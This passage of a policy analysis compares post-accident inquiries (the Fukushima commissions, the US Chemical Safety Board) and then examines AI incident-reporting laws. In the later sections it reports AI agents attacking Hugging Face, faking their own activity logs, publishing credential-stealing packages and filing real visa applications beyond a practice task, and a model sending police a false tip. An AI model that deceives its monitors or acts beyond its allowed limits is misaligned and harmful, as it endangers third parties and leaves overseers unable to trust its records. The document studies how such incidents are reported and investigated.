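| Legal basis | A special law, in force from October 30, 2011 | Cabinet decision | None | None |
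| What it could compel | Documents; it could also ask the Diet to use its own investigative powers | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing by law, but its witnesses were employees |
| Interviews | 1,167 | 772 | About 300 | About 600 |
| Open or closed | 19 public meetings; other interviews closed | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Duration | December 2011 to July 2012 | June 2011 to July 2012 | September 2011 to February 2012 | June 2011 to June 2012 |
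| Responsibility | A man-made disaster; blamed TEPCO, the regulators and the ministry as institutions | Blamed TEPCO clearly, the government more gently | A man-made disaster; blamed TEPCO and the regulators | Said nobody could have anticipated the size of the tsunami |

NAIIC interviewed more people than the Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations (the Hatamura committee), but it may not have been more thorough, because its interviews were shorter. It spent a little over 900 hours on them, about 46 minutes per person, while the Hatamura committee spent 1,479 hours, nearly two hours per person. Long interviews suited Hatamura, who wanted to know how each person had understood the situation at the time. NAIIC questioned 38 witnesses in public and streamed almost all of those sessions online, with interpretation into English, so that viewers could judge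 the answers.

TEPCO's inquiry shows what a company can leave out when it investigates itself. The published summary of TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2012) defended the company's preparations with a long table of its tsunami estimates, the highest of which for Fukushima Daiichi was 6.1 meters. The account of those preparations mentioned that engineers had made "trial calculations" in 2008 and argued that the method behind them was not yet settled, but it omitted their result of 15.7 meters.

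The other three inquiries rejected the claim that nobody could have anticipated the danger. After a public outcry, and under pressure from a new committee of outside experts, TEPCO admitted in October 2012 that it could have prevented the disaster.

### Did the earthquake damage the reactor first?

Three of the four inquiries attributed the loss of cooling to the tsunami. NAIIC thought the earthquake might already have damaged Unit 1. The cause mattered for every reactor in Japan, because a sea wall would not protect a plant's pipes from an earthquake.

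The two sides disagreed partly about the burden of proof. Radiation had kept everyone from examining the equipment properly. The Hatamura committee found no sign of serious earthquake damage and concluded there had probably been none. NAIIC thought TEPCO should not rule out damage it had not looked for, especially since it suited the company to blame an unexpected wave. Both positions were reasonable given what they knew in July 2012.

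NAIIC tried to inspect the isolation condenser on the fourth floor of Unit 1's reactor building, a cooling system whose pipes it suspected of leaking. On February 28, 2012, a TEPCO manager told one of its members, Mitsuhiko Tanaka, and his assistants that the floor was pitch dark, full of rubble and dangerously radioactive, and that TEPCO would not send anyone into the building with them. The radiation risk was real, as TEPCO workers who had gone up the previous October had each received more than 9 millisieverts in one visit, when the legal limit was 50 in a year. NAIIC gave up the inspection.

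Japan's new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, later sided with the tsunami explanation and gave its reasons in *Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014). NAIIC had argued that a small crack could have leaked tens of tons of water in ten hours without showing clearly in the readings, a loss that might have been enough to melt the core. The regulator calculated from the pressure data that any leak could have released at most 2.3 tons in that time, about 1 percent of the water in the reactor.

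NAIIC's doubts about the emergency power rested on a gap of a minute or two between the failures of Unit 1's two systems. The regulator used newly provided data from a plant recorder to time the first failure to the minute beginning at 15:35:59, roughly when the water came in. The switchboard that failed first stood where water could reach it more easily. The water workers saw on the fourth floor had probably sloshed out of the fuel pool on the floor above and burst through the joints of an overflow chamber.

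A regulator has an interest in the outcome when it reviews a case against reactors that it may soon have to approve. But other engineers can check these calculations and measurements, which are stronger evidence than NAIIC's inferences. NAIIC was right that others had settled the question too early, though it was probably wrong about the answer.

### Did TEPCO mean to abandon the plant?

As conditions at Unit 2 worsened on the night of March 14, TEPCO's president, Masataka Shimizu, telephoned several ministers about evacuating staff. They understood him to mean everyone, which would have left nobody to pump water into the reactors and fuel pools. Before dawn Kan summoned Shimizu, then went to TEPCO's headquarters and told the people there that the company could not abandon the plant. About 650 workers left the plant that morning and about 70 remained.

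Kan's supporters believed that he had saved eastern Japan. TEPCO insisted that it had always meant to keep a core team there, and its report devoted 15 pages to this. The private inquiry could not establish what TEPCO had intended, but it leaned toward Kan's account, because TEPCO's president, Shimizu, would hardly have needed to call senior politicians in the middle of the night if he only wanted to move nonessential staff. The Hatamura committee left the matter open but noted that Shimizu had never explicitly told the ministers that anyone would stay.

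NAIIC concluded that Kan had not stopped a total withdrawal, and gave four reasons. Nobody at the plant had considered leaving it entirely. Headquarters had discussed the conditions for an evacuation but had left no trace of a decision to pull everyone out, and the plan it settled on before Kan summoned Shimizu kept the emergency team in place. The head of NISA, whom Shimizu had also called, hadn't taken the call as a request for a full withdrawal. Officials at the government's local emergency center, who were connected to TEPCO's video conferences, hadn't understood the company to be discussing one either. NAIIC blamed Shimizu for the misunderstanding because he had been vague while trying to find out what the prime minister's office wanted.

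The committee that Kan appointed left his claim open, and NAIIC, the commission that his opponents had pushed for, rejected it. This could suggest political bias, but NAIIC's finding also cleared TEPCO, the company it criticized most severely, and NAIIC based it on what several separate groups of people knew that night. The private inquiry had less evidence because TEPCO's top executives refused to talk to it or give it documents. It had much more evidence about how the politicians had understood Shimizu than about what his colleagues were planning.

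Still, NAIIC's evidence doesn't entirely settle what Shimizu intended when he phoned. The plan to keep some people behind is good evidence of what the company would have done, but weaker evidence of what its president was willing to ask for earlier that night.

### Could the radiation forecasts have helped?

The inquiries also disagreed about SPEEDI, a computer system for predicting where the wind would carry radioactive material. Japan had spent three decades and 12 billion yen on it. The earthquake and tsunami cut off the data on how much radiation the plant was releasing, and the government ordered evacuations without using the forecasts. Some residents fled to places with higher radiation.

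The Hatamura committee and the private inquiry thought that a forecast based on weather alone could have told officials which way to send people. NAIIC thought that such a forecast would have been too inaccurate without the release data. All three agreed that the data was missing, so more documents would not have settled the disagreement. They differed over how accurate a forecast must be to be worth using in an emergency. For someone choosing between a road to the northwest and a road to the south, a rough idea of the wind is probably better than none, so the two inquiries without legal powers have the better argument.

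### Powers, members and methods

NAIIC had the most power of the commissions, which mainly helped it expose dealings between the regulators and the companies. It was not the most accurate, and its powers did not give it the better answer on the earthquake or the radiation forecasts. NAIIC made more than 2,000 requests for documents and used its legal right to demand them for 13 items. It never asked the Diet to compel a witness, because every witness it needed cooperated.

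Although the threat of compulsion may explain the cooperation, the Hatamura committee had no power to compel anyone and still interviewed TEPCO managers, regulators and Kan himself. The government backed the committee, and the Cabinet had told everyone involved to cooperate. TEPCO's leaders turned down the private inquiry, which had no official standing. Official status therefore seems to get people to talk, while legal power matters most for obtaining documents an agency wants to withhold, such as those NISA held back from NAIIC.

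Membership better explains the dispute over the earthquake. Tanaka, the member who wanted to see the condenser, was a science journalist who had once helped design reactor equipment, and he had argued before his appointment that the earthquake damaged Unit 1. Another member, Katsuhiko Ishibashi, was a seismologist who had warned for years that an earthquake could cause a nuclear disaster. NAIIC needed members like these to keep the question open when TEPCO wanted to close it, but they may also have made the commission slow to give it up. Expertise alone can't explain the difference, since the Hatamura committee also had a seismologist, Kazuo Oike.

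The Hatamura committee's staff may have mattered as much as its members. Officials on loan from government ministries made up much of the secretariat, alongside eight outside experts. Lukner and Sakaki found it remarkable that the committee described a "myth of safety" without explaining its origin or discussing the close ties between regulators and power companies. An official who expects to return to a ministry has an obvious reason to avoid that subject. The committee members were not especially timid; one of them, the historian Hitoshi Yoshioka, was a well-known critic of Japan's nuclear policy.

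A more innocent explanation is Hatamura's method. He studied how an organization can fail without anyone in it intending harm, and he did not set out to assign individual responsibility. An investigator with that aim spends more time on what people misunderstood than on whom they were trying to please. NAIIC also declined to blame individuals, but it treated the relationship between the companies and the regulators as the root cause and looked for evidence of it.

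Nobody can cleanly separate these explanations, because the four inquiries differed in so many ways. They also borrowed from each other. The private inquiry took much of its technical account from the Hatamura committee's interim report, and NAIIC had that report from its first month, so when several inquiries agree on a technical fact, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. More than one inquiry was worth having because each had reasons to examine things that another did not.

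### Late, new and temporary

A temporary commission's short life causes its drawbacks, but it also gives the commission an advantage over a permanent agency. Its members don't have to work with the regulator or the industry afterward, so they can be blunt, and companies have little time to befriend them.

One problem with commissions set up after an accident is delay. The Kemeny Commission got its subpoena power quickly, eight weeks after the Three Mile Island accident. NAIIC, which investigated Fukushima, held its first meeting on December 19, 2011, more than nine months after the tsunami. By then the Hatamura committee had heard from over 450 people, and TEPCO had published an interim version of its own account. On the American schedule, a commission on the Hugging Face attack would have received its powers in September 2026, after OpenAI had rebuilt the compromised machines and published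 its technical report. On the Japanese schedule, it would start work in April 2027.

Recruiting staff takes up more of the time. The Kemeny Commission had to build a staff of more than 60 as its deadline approached. It replaced its chief counsel less than two weeks after Carter signed the subpoena law, and the director of its technical staff the following month. Many of its staff came from government agencies, including the Department of Energy. In Japan, the inquiries competed for the same leaders. Kiyoshi Kurokawa was chairing the private inquiry when the Diet asked him to lead NAIIC, and he left to do so.

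A commission also can't defend its advice after it disbands. Kemeny's commission recommended that a single administrator replace the five people who ran the NRC. Carter kept the five and gave their chairman more authority. There may have been good reasons for this, but the commission had disbanded and couldn't dispute them.

In February 2013, the newspaper Asahi Shimbun reported that TEPCO had misled NAIIC about how dark the fourth floor of Unit 1 was. The cover over the building let in daylight and had lamps inside, so parts of the floor were not pitch dark. NAIIC had dissolved the previous summer, so it could not question the TEPCO manager again or send someone to look. TEPCO appointed three lawyers to examine its dealings with NAIIC. They interviewed TEPCO's staff but nobody from the commission, saying that its members were bound to secrecy.

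TEPCO chose the panel of lawyers that decided whether it had lied to the Diet's investigators. The lawyers found that the manager had made an honest mistake about when workers installed the cover, and that no superior had told him what to say. His emails from before the meeting support this, since he had also told colleagues that the floor was dark. The lawyers nevertheless concluded that the false statement and the refusal to provide an escort had obstructed the Diet's investigation.

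The commission's evidence was also hard to use after the commission disbanded. Operators at Unit 1 had switched off the isolation condenser 11 minutes after it started. TEPCO said it had been cooling the reactor too quickly, but the operators told NAIIC that they were checking for a leak because the pressure was falling fast. If so, the operators had shared NAIIC's suspicion about the pipes from the start. The Nuclear Regulation Authority asked the National Diet Library, which held the commission's records, for the operators' testimony. The library refused, saying its disclosure rules did not cover documents connected with lawmaking, and the regulator set the question aside.

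## The US Chemical Safety Board

A standing board still has investigators and legal powers when new evidence turns up years after an accident. The United States has had one for chemical accidents since 1998, the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB). It can't write regulations or fine anyone, and Congress sets its budget every year. The board has about 40 employees, according to the J. J. Keller Compliance Network, which helps companies follow safety rules. A new board for AI incidents would probably start out on a similar scale. The CSB has carried out some excellent investigations, but it has also struggled for long periods to finish any.

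### What the law created

Congress created the CSB in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, six years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The law, reproduced in the CSB's *Legislative Authority*, requires the board to determine the cause of every accidental release involving a death, a serious injury or major property damage, and to publish its findings. An accidental release is an unexpected escape of a hazardous substance into the open air from a fixed site, such as a refinery or factory. The NTSB leads investigations of transport-related releases.

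The president appoints the board's five members to five-year terms, with the Senate's consent. Members must have expertise in fields such as accident reconstruction, safety engineering or toxicology. The president can remove a member for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. One of the five is the chairperson, who also runs the agency from day to day. An investigators' report becomes official only when a majority of the members votes to approve it.

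Two regulators already worked in this field. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) makes companies plan for releases that could harm people and the environment. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor, protects workers. Both can inspect plants and seek penalties. The CSB can propose rules to either agency, which must respond in writing, but neither may supervise the board or review its reports. The law also lets the board issue subpoenas and enter accident sites, and it bars the use of the board's conclusions in lawsuits for damages.

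To limit duplication, the law requires the CSB and OSHA to agree on how to divide the work. But the CSB may not leave certain accidents to anyone else, including any release that kills or seriously injures a member of the public. This makes sense because OSHA's job is to protect employees, and a cloud of chlorine can also harm people outside the factory.

### Seven years without a budget

The board could not use any of these powers until 1998, because it had no money. The Clinton administration was trying to shrink the government, and in 1995 it chose to leave the board unfunded and have EPA and OSHA investigate chemical accidents themselves.

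The regulators did not do this job well. The Environmental Defense Fund's *National Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board Created* describes three failures. After a fatal explosion at a refinery in Martinez, California, in January 1997, EPA officials could not get into the plant. That May, a chemical explosion damaged a building at the Hanford nuclear weapons site, and OSHA declined to investigate because it believed it had no authority there. The report on an accident that killed several workers in Lodi, New Jersey, had still not appeared more than two years later. The Fund wanted a separate board and so had every reason to pick bad cases, but the first two show gaps in the regulators' legal authority or access that more effort would not have closed.

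Congress then funded the CSB, which opened in January 1998, more than seven years after it was legally established.

### Texas City, from explosion to final report

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit that made ingredients for gasoline. The CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reports that they pumped flammable liquid into a tall distillation tower for about three hours without letting any out. A faulty gauge showed the level falling, and a separate high-level alarm did not sound. The liquid spilled over the top into a pipe, and its weight forced open the emergency valves.

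Those valves led to a blowdown drum, an old type of safety equipment with a stack open to the air. A flare, the safer alternative, would have burned off the vapor. The drum overflowed, and liquid shot out of the stack. It formed a vapor cloud, which an idling truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. Everyone who died had been in or near temporary office trailers close to the drum.

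CSB investigators arrived the next day. The CSB's *Investigation of the March 23, 2005, Explosion and Fire* (2007) states that over the following two years they interviewed 370 people, reviewed more than 30,000 documents and tested the instruments. They also brought in specialists on distillation, blast damage and safety culture. By January 2007 the work had cost more than $2 million, the most the agency had ever spent on an investigation, according to *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board*.

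The board released some findings and recommendations before its final report, which took two years. Five months after the explosion, it called on BP's directors to set up an independent panel on the company's safety culture. In October 2005 it presented its first findings to refinery workers and residents of Texas City. A year later it published its findings on BP's budget cuts, and the next day it urged the American Petroleum Institute to press refineries to get rid of drums like the one at Texas City. Other refineries could act on that advice months before the final report. An AI investigator would have even more need to publish early, because companies replace their models so quickly.

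The investigators looked beyond the broken gauge and the operators, who broke the written startup procedure, and asked why BP had left the equipment in such poor condition. In 1999, shortly after BP took over Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, BP's chief executive ordered every part of the business to cut fixed spending by 25 percent. Merritt (2007), who chaired the CSB, told Congress that the cut was especially unwise at a refinery as old and run-down as Texas City. She quoted an internal BP report from 2002, which found that people at the refinery tended "to accept cost reductions without challenge" and kept quiet when cuts made the plant less safe.

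The board had to connect a budget cut in 1999 to an explosion in 2005, and the drum provides the best link. Amoco's own standards called for a flare whenever it made a major change to such a system, but in 1997 the company replaced the drum with another of the same kind. In 2002 BP's engineers proposed connecting it to a flare, but the company chose a cheaper option. With a flare, the overfilled tower would probably have caused a much smaller accident. BP said it disagreed with parts of the final report but didn't say which, according to *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* (Dittrick, 2007). Some of the evidence was hard to dispute because it came from BP's own audits.

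BP also measured safety by the wrong things. It focused on reducing ordinary workplace injuries, such as falls and cuts, and did much less about the risk of an explosion. A refinery can get very good at preventing falls without fixing any faulty gauges. Similarly, TEPCO's central risk meetings never listed a severe accident as a risk.

The CSB found that the regulator, OSHA, had made the same mistake. According to EHS Today's *CSB* (2007), OSHA had a rule for preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases, but it sent its inspectors mainly to workplaces with high injury rates and so gave less attention to rare disasters. Several people had died in accidents at Texas City over the previous thirty years, yet OSHA had done only one planned inspection there under that rule, in 1998. OSHA's enforcement director, Richard Fairfax, replied that the agency had worked hard to send its staff where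 they were most needed, according to CBS News.

OSHA also investigated the explosion and fined BP about $21 million in September 2005, a year and a half before the CSB finished. This enforcement was quick and severe, but an OSHA inspector writing up BP's violations had no reason to add that OSHA itself had hardly inspected the refinery.

On March 20, 2007, all five members voted for the final report at a public meeting in Texas City, in front of more than 200 people. The CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes "Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels* (2007) announced the result. The board made 26 recommendations to nine organizations, and the CSB later counted 25 of them as successfully closed, with one to OSHA still open.

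### What a small board can investigate

The CSB would struggle to repeat the Texas City investigation often. Its budget for fiscal year 2026 was $14 million, roughly a tenth of what the NTSB gets. At 2007 prices, that would pay for about seven investigations of that size, with nothing left for other work.

The law requires the board to investigate any release that kills or seriously injures someone, but the board has never come close to doing so. For most of its history it didn't even have a reliable count of these releases. The 1990 law required the board to make companies report their accidents, but the board issued the rule, *Accidental Release Reporting* (2020), only in February 2020, after the nonprofit Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) sued and won. Companies have since reported hundreds of accidents, while the board usually opens a handful of investigations a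 year. Being selective is reasonable, because one thorough report on a common hazard may do more good than fifty thin ones, but it means that most companies that have a serious accident will never face a CSB investigation.

CSB investigations generally take six to 18 months, and sometimes longer, according to *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster* (Sherwood, 2026). That is generally faster than the NTSB's average of 20.3 months, but for much of the past fifteen years the CSB has been far slower.

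### The crisis of the 2010s

The CSB's worst trouble began after President Obama made Rafael Moure-Eraso, an expert on workplace health, its chairperson in 2010. He fell out with other board members and many of the staff, and experienced investigators left. In 2013 the EPA's inspector general, who also oversees the CSB, complained to Congress that the board was withholding documents. The inspector general wanted them for an inquiry into whether the CSB's leaders had learned the names of employees who had filed confidential complaints.

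The board fell behind on its reports. It took four years to approve the final report on an April 2010 explosion that killed seven workers at a refinery in Anacortes, Washington. In June 2014 a House committee held a hearing on mismanagement and retaliation at the agency. At a late-night meeting in January 2015, Chairperson Moure-Eraso and one other member outvoted the third to give the chairperson more control. Moure-Eraso resigned two months later, after members of Congress had called for his removal.

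The CSB's internal conflict came from the law that set it up, not from its opponents. The law put one member in charge of the staff, gave the others a vote on the results, and provided no good way to settle a fight between them. Independence from EPA and OSHA did not help, because it meant no department head could step in early.

Vacancies caused the next crisis. By 2020 the chair, Katherine Lemos, was the only member left. Claims Journal's *Chemical Safety Watchdog To Proceed, With Only One Board Member* (2020) reported that the agency called this a "quorum of one" and that Lemos planned to keep approving final reports. One member's approval carries much less weight than the 5–0 vote on the Texas City report. PEER's *Understaffed Chemical Safety Board Ripe for Revamp as Probes Lag* quotes a description of the agency in this period as "running on fumes", with more than a dozen investigations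 open and staff taking on managers' work.

Rolfsen (2022) reported that the inspector general's 2022 review of the agency largely confirmed complaints that lawmakers and companies had been making for five years. The review recommended filling investigators' jobs faster and making sure that someone took over the work when an employee left. Two new members who had joined in February, Steve Owens and Sylvia Johnson, agreed that there was "much work to be done" and said that they were hiring investigators and shortening the review of draft reports, according to Safety+Health's *EPA Inspector General report points out problems at Chemical Safety Board*.

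It worked, and in December 2023 the board announced that it had cleared the entire backlog, which had included cases from as far back as 2016, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts*. Owens and Johnson did this with at most one other board member, Catherine Sandoval, who joined in February 2023, so the empty seats can't fully explain the earlier delays. Having enough investigators, and a chairperson who could work with them, seems to have mattered more than having five members.

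### Six attempts to close it

President Trump proposed ending the CSB's funding in every budget of his first term, and Congress funded it each time. He proposed it again in 2025 and 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *CSB and the 119th Congress* (2025) explains that a president can't abolish the board alone because it exists by statute. A president can instead try to close it by asking Congress to give it no money.

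Under the 2025 plan, the CSB was to start closing before Congress had voted and pay for the closure with its emergency fund of $844,145, according to Mondaq's *President's FY 2026 Budget Requests Would Eliminate CSB, Reorganize CPSC*. The request was made in the agency's own name and included the complaint that the CSB "recommends policies that they have no authority to create or enforce", which is true of any safety investigator. Jordan Barab, a former OSHA official, told The Spokesman-Review that the wording was so unusual that the White House must have imposed it. By law, no official can require the board to submit its budget requests for approval before they go to Congress. If Barab was right, that clause did not protect the board in this case.

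A year later the CSB's *Budget Request FY 2027* asked for $0 again, this time to "streamline functions across government". The White House gave Sherwood two further reasons: that the CSB was "an unconstitutional independent agency", because the president should control everything in the executive branch, and that EPA and OSHA could do the same work.

The second argument is weak. EPA and OSHA were the only agencies doing this work in the 1990s, and they left gaps. They also can't be expected to criticize themselves as the CSB criticized OSHA after Texas City. The constitutional argument is more serious for anyone designing a board for AI, because it would apply to any federal investigator whom the president can't direct or freely dismiss.

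The chemical industry has not joined the campaign. Its trade association, the American Chemistry Council, told Bloomberg Government that it was lobbying the White House and Congress to keep the board. Companies probably like the board partly because it can't punish them, but they also benefit from its reports. A company can learn from an explosion at a competitor's similar plant and avoid one at its own. The record gives little sign that the industry has captured the board.

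On May 26, 2026, while the White House was trying to close the CSB, a tank holding up to 900,000 gallons of caustic liquid burst at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, killing 11 people. It was one of the deadliest American workplace accidents in decades. The CSB sent a team within days. By late August it had found that an inspection contractor had called the tank "not fit for continued service" ten months before it failed, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (2026). The investigation could easily run into late 2027, but when it began, the agency had money only until the end of September 2026.

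### Money, members and time

Congress has funded the CSB every year since it opened. For fiscal year 2026, a House committee voted to give it $8.2 million and a Senate committee $14.4 million, according to Safety+Health's *Senate committee advances bill that would preserve Chemical Safety Board funding*. The final figure was much closer to the Senate's. It was only $400,000 less than the year before, according to *Lack of Full Board Presents Operational Challenges for CSB* (2026) by AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists. For fiscal year 2027, House Republicans have again proposed a cut, of more than 40 percent. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own version of the funding bill on November 12. Neither version had become law by early December, when the agency was running on stopgap funding that expires on December 11 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment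 to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520*, 2026).

Yearly appropriations have done less direct damage than the repeated threats might suggest, but they have probably done some harm that budget figures don't show. An experienced engineer considering a job at the CSB has to take into account that it may be gone in a few months, and a manager can't sensibly plan a two-year investigation on a ten-week budget. Nobody seems to have measured how many good candidates the agency has lost this way.

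The longest gap in funding was the first, when the board had no finished reports and few people would have noticed its absence. By 2017 it had investigated Texas City and many other cases, and had won supporters in both parties and in the industry. A board for AI would have no such record in its first budget fight. Congress could create one by law, with good powers and guarantees of independence, and then not fund it for years.

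Despite the threats to the present board, Owens and Johnson publicly opposed the administration's 2026 plan to loosen rules on preventing chemical disasters, calling it "a significant step backwards", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Federal Chemical Safety Board Sends Warning on Trump Disaster Policy*. This was brave, but a board that the White House already wants to abolish may feel it has little to lose, and an agency hoping to regain favor might be more careful.

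The CSB is small, so a vacancy that a large department could easily cover can be a serious setback. Its post of chief information officer has been empty since June 2025, and the EPA Office of Inspector General's *The CSB's Fiscal Year 2026 Top Management Challenges* (2026) lists weak information security as one of the agency's two main problems. Such weakness could matter more at an agency investigating AI incidents, which might hold a company's model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief would value those more than most refinery blueprints.

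The agency's other main problem is vacancies on its board, which has not had all five members since 2011. Sandoval left in July 2025, and in September 2026 the CSB's website still listed only Owens and Johnson. Nothing passes if they disagree, and if one leaves, the other can approve a budget but not a report or a recommendation, since the rules no longer allow what Lemos planned in 2020. Both terms end in February 2027, according to Safety+Health's *Inspector general says vacant seats may hinder Chemical Safety Board's effectiveness*, and the law has no clause letting members stay until successors arrive. Unless the president nominates someone and the Senate agrees, the Longview investigators could finish their work and have nobody to approve the report, even with the agency fully funded.

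## What triggers an investigation and what evidence must be kept

A board with enough money, staff and members can still miss an accident if nobody tells it. Chemical explosions are hard to hide, but people near OpenAI's offices had no way of noticing the attack on Hugging Face. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that Zaheed Kara wrote for the think tank GovAI in September 2026, points out that the public learned of that summer's AI incidents from AI companies, the companies their agents had broken into, independent researchers and government evaluators. Several governments already required AI companies to report incidents, but those laws had not reliably revealed them.

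### What the state laws cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law recognizes four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them without authorization, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
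- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law reserves this term for a single event that kills or seriously injures "more than 50 people" or does over $1 billion in property damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

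Under these definitions, if a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would usually not have to report the theft until somebody got hurt. SB 53's whistleblower protections define the same term more broadly. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* shows that their definition also covers thefts of weights that damage property and includes models below the computing threshold. California therefore protects some employees because they deal with incidents that their employer doesn't have to report.

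New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a reportable incident the same way as California's SB 53 (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. New York allows 72 hours, and reports go to a new office in its Department of Financial Services. Unlike California's law, New York's covers only models developed or operated at least partly in the state (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026). Illinois also requires reports to state authorities and an independent audit every year.

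### Did OpenAI have to report the attack?

On August 10, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The attack injured nobody and caused far less than a billion dollars in damage, so only the clause on deception could have applied.

Arnold and Llerena had examined that clause in July and found some doubt about whether each part was met. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may just have used every available means to finish the task. The test was meant to measure hacking, so it probably wasn't "designed to elicit" deception. The increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest part to satisfy, because an attack with no injuries and limited costs falls far short of mass casualties.

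The first of those doubts has since weakened. In late August, the outside researchers whom OpenAI had let in reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This looks much more like deception, although the agents may have been trying to fool the test's automated scorer rather than the people monitoring them. The agents also did two things that SB 53 associates with catastrophe, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading their developer's control. A lawyer could now make a respectable case that OpenAI had to report.

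But the company makes this judgment first, and in private. If it decides that the clause doesn't apply, the state may never receive a report that would let it review that decision. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often can't tell whether an incident shows increased risk until somebody has investigated it, and reports are supposed to provide the information for that investigation. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

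### The European rules

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that legislators wrote the definition of a serious incident for finished AI systems and never adapted it to the models inside them. The definition covers death and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental-rights law, and "serious harm to property or the environment". Property here seems to mean physical objects, which would exclude stolen data. SB 53 explicitly includes intangible property, but only toward its billion-dollar threshold.

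The Commission has tried to close this gap by interpretation. Its guidelines treat a "serious cybersecurity breach" as a serious incident, and so does the code of practice that OpenAI and other developers have signed. Under the code, a developer must report such a breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, even indirectly. LawAI argues that these breaches include attacks by a model as well as attacks on one. That seems the better reading, since the code lists hacking by models among the risks developers must manage. However, neither the code nor the guidelines bind the courts.

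OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, but it did not report an incident in May 2026, when its agents flooded the public software registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages. Some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials. A regulator that wants to hear about the first attack surely wants to hear about the second, though OpenAI's lawyers may have seen a real legal difference between the two.

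The act also applies mainly to models on the European market. An unreleased OpenAI model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, but agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on July 9, during the incident. If only unreleased models had been involved, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument for saying nothing.

### The visa applications

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a much less serious incident, which Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. Anthropic had asked a model it was testing to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised.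 Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

That month the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two federal security agencies published voluntary guidance with a category that fits this case better, the control incident. In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator has set. An incident can qualify even if it affects no one outside the company. The table applies each definition to the two cases.

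| Definition | Hugging Face attack | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California), RAISE Act (New York) and SB 315 (Illinois), which share one definition | No, according to California officials, but arguable under the deception clause | No. Nobody died or was injured, and there is no sign that the model deceived Anthropic |
| EU AI Act, read literally | Probably not, because there was no physical damage | No |
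| EU guidelines and code of practice | Probably yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Probably not, because the model used a public form and broke into nothing |
| Voluntary federal guidance | Yes | Probably yes |

Even the last answer is arguable, because if nothing blocked the model from reaching the live website, it didn't get past a control. A reporting rule should therefore also cover a model that acts on real systems when its operator meant it only to practice.

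Another of Anthropic's disclosures shows how the deadlines give a developer more time if it monitors its models badly. In July, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the police in early October. Even if SB 53 had covered the tip, its 15 days would have started only in late September. LawAI proposes requiring developers to maintain reasonable ways of detecting incidents as well as to report them.

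### A report without an investigation

SB 53 requires very little information about a qualifying incident. The developer must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and must say whether the incident involved internal use of the model. If the developer learns more later, it may amend the report but doesn't have to. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) criticizes the three state laws for requiring a report without specifying what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep.

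The text of SB 53 supports him. The law requires the Office of Emergency Services to review the reports but doesn't authorize it to order a technical investigation. When developers publish a safety document with parts removed, they must keep the full text for five years, but the law has no such rule for incident logs. A developer could file its one-paragraph report and delete the transcripts the next day without violating SB 53.

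Deleting the logs might violate other laws. American courts can punish a company for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit, and destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime. After an attack as public as the one on Hugging Face, any competent lawyer would tell the company to keep everything. The legal gap matters most for near misses, which *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines as events that could have caused harm but did not. A company is unlikely to expect a lawsuit over harm that didn't happen, so it may delete the logs in a routine cleanup.

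In a brief for GovAI, Kara recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Kara also wants governments to specify what data developers must preserve, and to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The EU's rules have no such requirement, although signatories of the code of practice agree to keep their documentation of a serious incident for at least five years.

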